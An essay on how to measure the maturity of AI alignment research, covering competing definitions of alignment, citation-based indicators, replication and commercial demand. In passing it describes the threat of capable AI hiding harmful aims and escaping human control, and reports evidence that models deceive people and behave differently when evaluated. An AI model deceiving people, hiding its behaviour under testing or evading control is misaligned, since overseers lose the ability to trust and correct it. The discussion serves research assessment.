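Researchers disagree about what alignment's main problem is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that share the name. Under the first, an aligned system reliably does the tasks people give it. Under the second, it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. A system can cause such harm even when it works exactly as its developers wish. The third concerns very capable future systems, which might pursue harmful aims, hide them from people and escape human control.

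Jha and colleagues treat InstructGPT as a leading example of the first ideal. By that standard, preference training comes close to being the field's answer and its maturity would matter a great deal, though it might matter little for preventing a takeover. They argue that the ideals can also conflict. A method that makes a model state fewer falsehoods helps with reliability, but people worried about takeover may object that it also makes a badly aligned model more competent. Two readers looking at the same citations could therefore disagree about whether a paper is progress or a small step backwards.

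The evidence suggests that the field is at a much earlier stage on the harder problems. Juric, Sandic and Brcic found in *AI safety* (2020) that publications had increased significantly since 2015 but most of the technical issues were still open. They considered value alignment the most important long-term topic. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes a meeting where attendance had grown to more than 300 researchers, who discussed evidence that leading models already deceive people and behave differently under evaluation, with defences lagging behind.

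Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers that reduced ten kinds of misbehavior, but wrote that whether such automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI "is hard to measure". Mature fields have accepted tests for their central problems, but alignment research doesn't yet have one for whether a highly capable system is safe to trust with work that people can't check.

### Better indicators

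The simplest improvement is to report citation density twice, once for all alignment research and once without preference training. If the second figure were close to the first, the field's citation density would not depend on its most commercial area. Researchers should compare papers over the same number of years after publication, because newer papers have had less time to be cited. They should also list the papers they removed, so that others can change which papers count as preference training and check whether the result holds.

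Some more elaborate citation measures would not solve the problem. Huang calls a paper a "topic initiator" if its topic's share of the conference at least doubles over the following years. This depends only on the paper's topic and year, so every paper on a topic that is about to grow this much gets the label, even if nobody uses it. Huang's preferred measure of disruption was also unstable. Its rankings of individual papers hardly agreed between two versions of the procedure that sampled different numbers of paths through the network, in a different order. Huang therefore recommends drawing conclusions about groups of papers rather than single ones.

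Classifying citations by purpose would be more informative than counting them. One good measure is the share of citations that extend earlier work, because it counts cases in which someone changed a method or dataset and reported what happened. That share was only about 1% in the sample of NLP papers that Jurgens and colleagues labelled by hand, so researchers would have to label about 2,300 citations from each period to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2%. They should also count citations that indicate use of earlier work. Because authors gain little from calling their own work an extension, readers should label the citations by comparing the two papers, not just by reading the citing sentence.

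To measure replication, researchers could take the central claims of, say, 50 alignment papers from three years ago and look for every later attempt to test them by people with no stake in the result. They could judge whether the field checks its work by the number of attempts, and whether those checks are real by the number that failed. Replication matters more for safety than for most research because, as Navaie points out, a claim about capability needs only a demonstration that a system can do something, while a claim about safety has to rule out behavior that may be rare or that a model may hide during a test. One team's failure to find such behavior is weak support for a safety claim.

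The strongest evidence of maturity would be research that builds on earlier work in areas without much product demand, because the commercial explanation doesn't predict it. Suppose a maturing field would show substantial research of this kind 60% of the time, and an immature one 15% of the time. Finding it would multiply the odds of maturity by four and raise the earlier 36% probability to about 70%. This calculation assumes that the two observations are independent given the field's maturity. A general habit of generous citing would break that assumption by raising citation density both in these areas and in commercial ones, so the second observation should be that papers extend or replicate earlier work, not just that they cite it.

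Most areas of alignment research have some commercial demand. Companies want to know what their agents are doing, so there is a market for work on monitoring and interpretability. There is less of a market so far for work on supervising answers that nobody can check or on models that hide their aims. Researchers could ask people who build AI products to rank the 17 areas by how much they would pay for progress in each, before anyone looks at the citations. If later papers in the lowest-ranked areas used and corrected earlier results as often as papers on preference training do, demand would be a poor explanation for how often papers build on earlier work.
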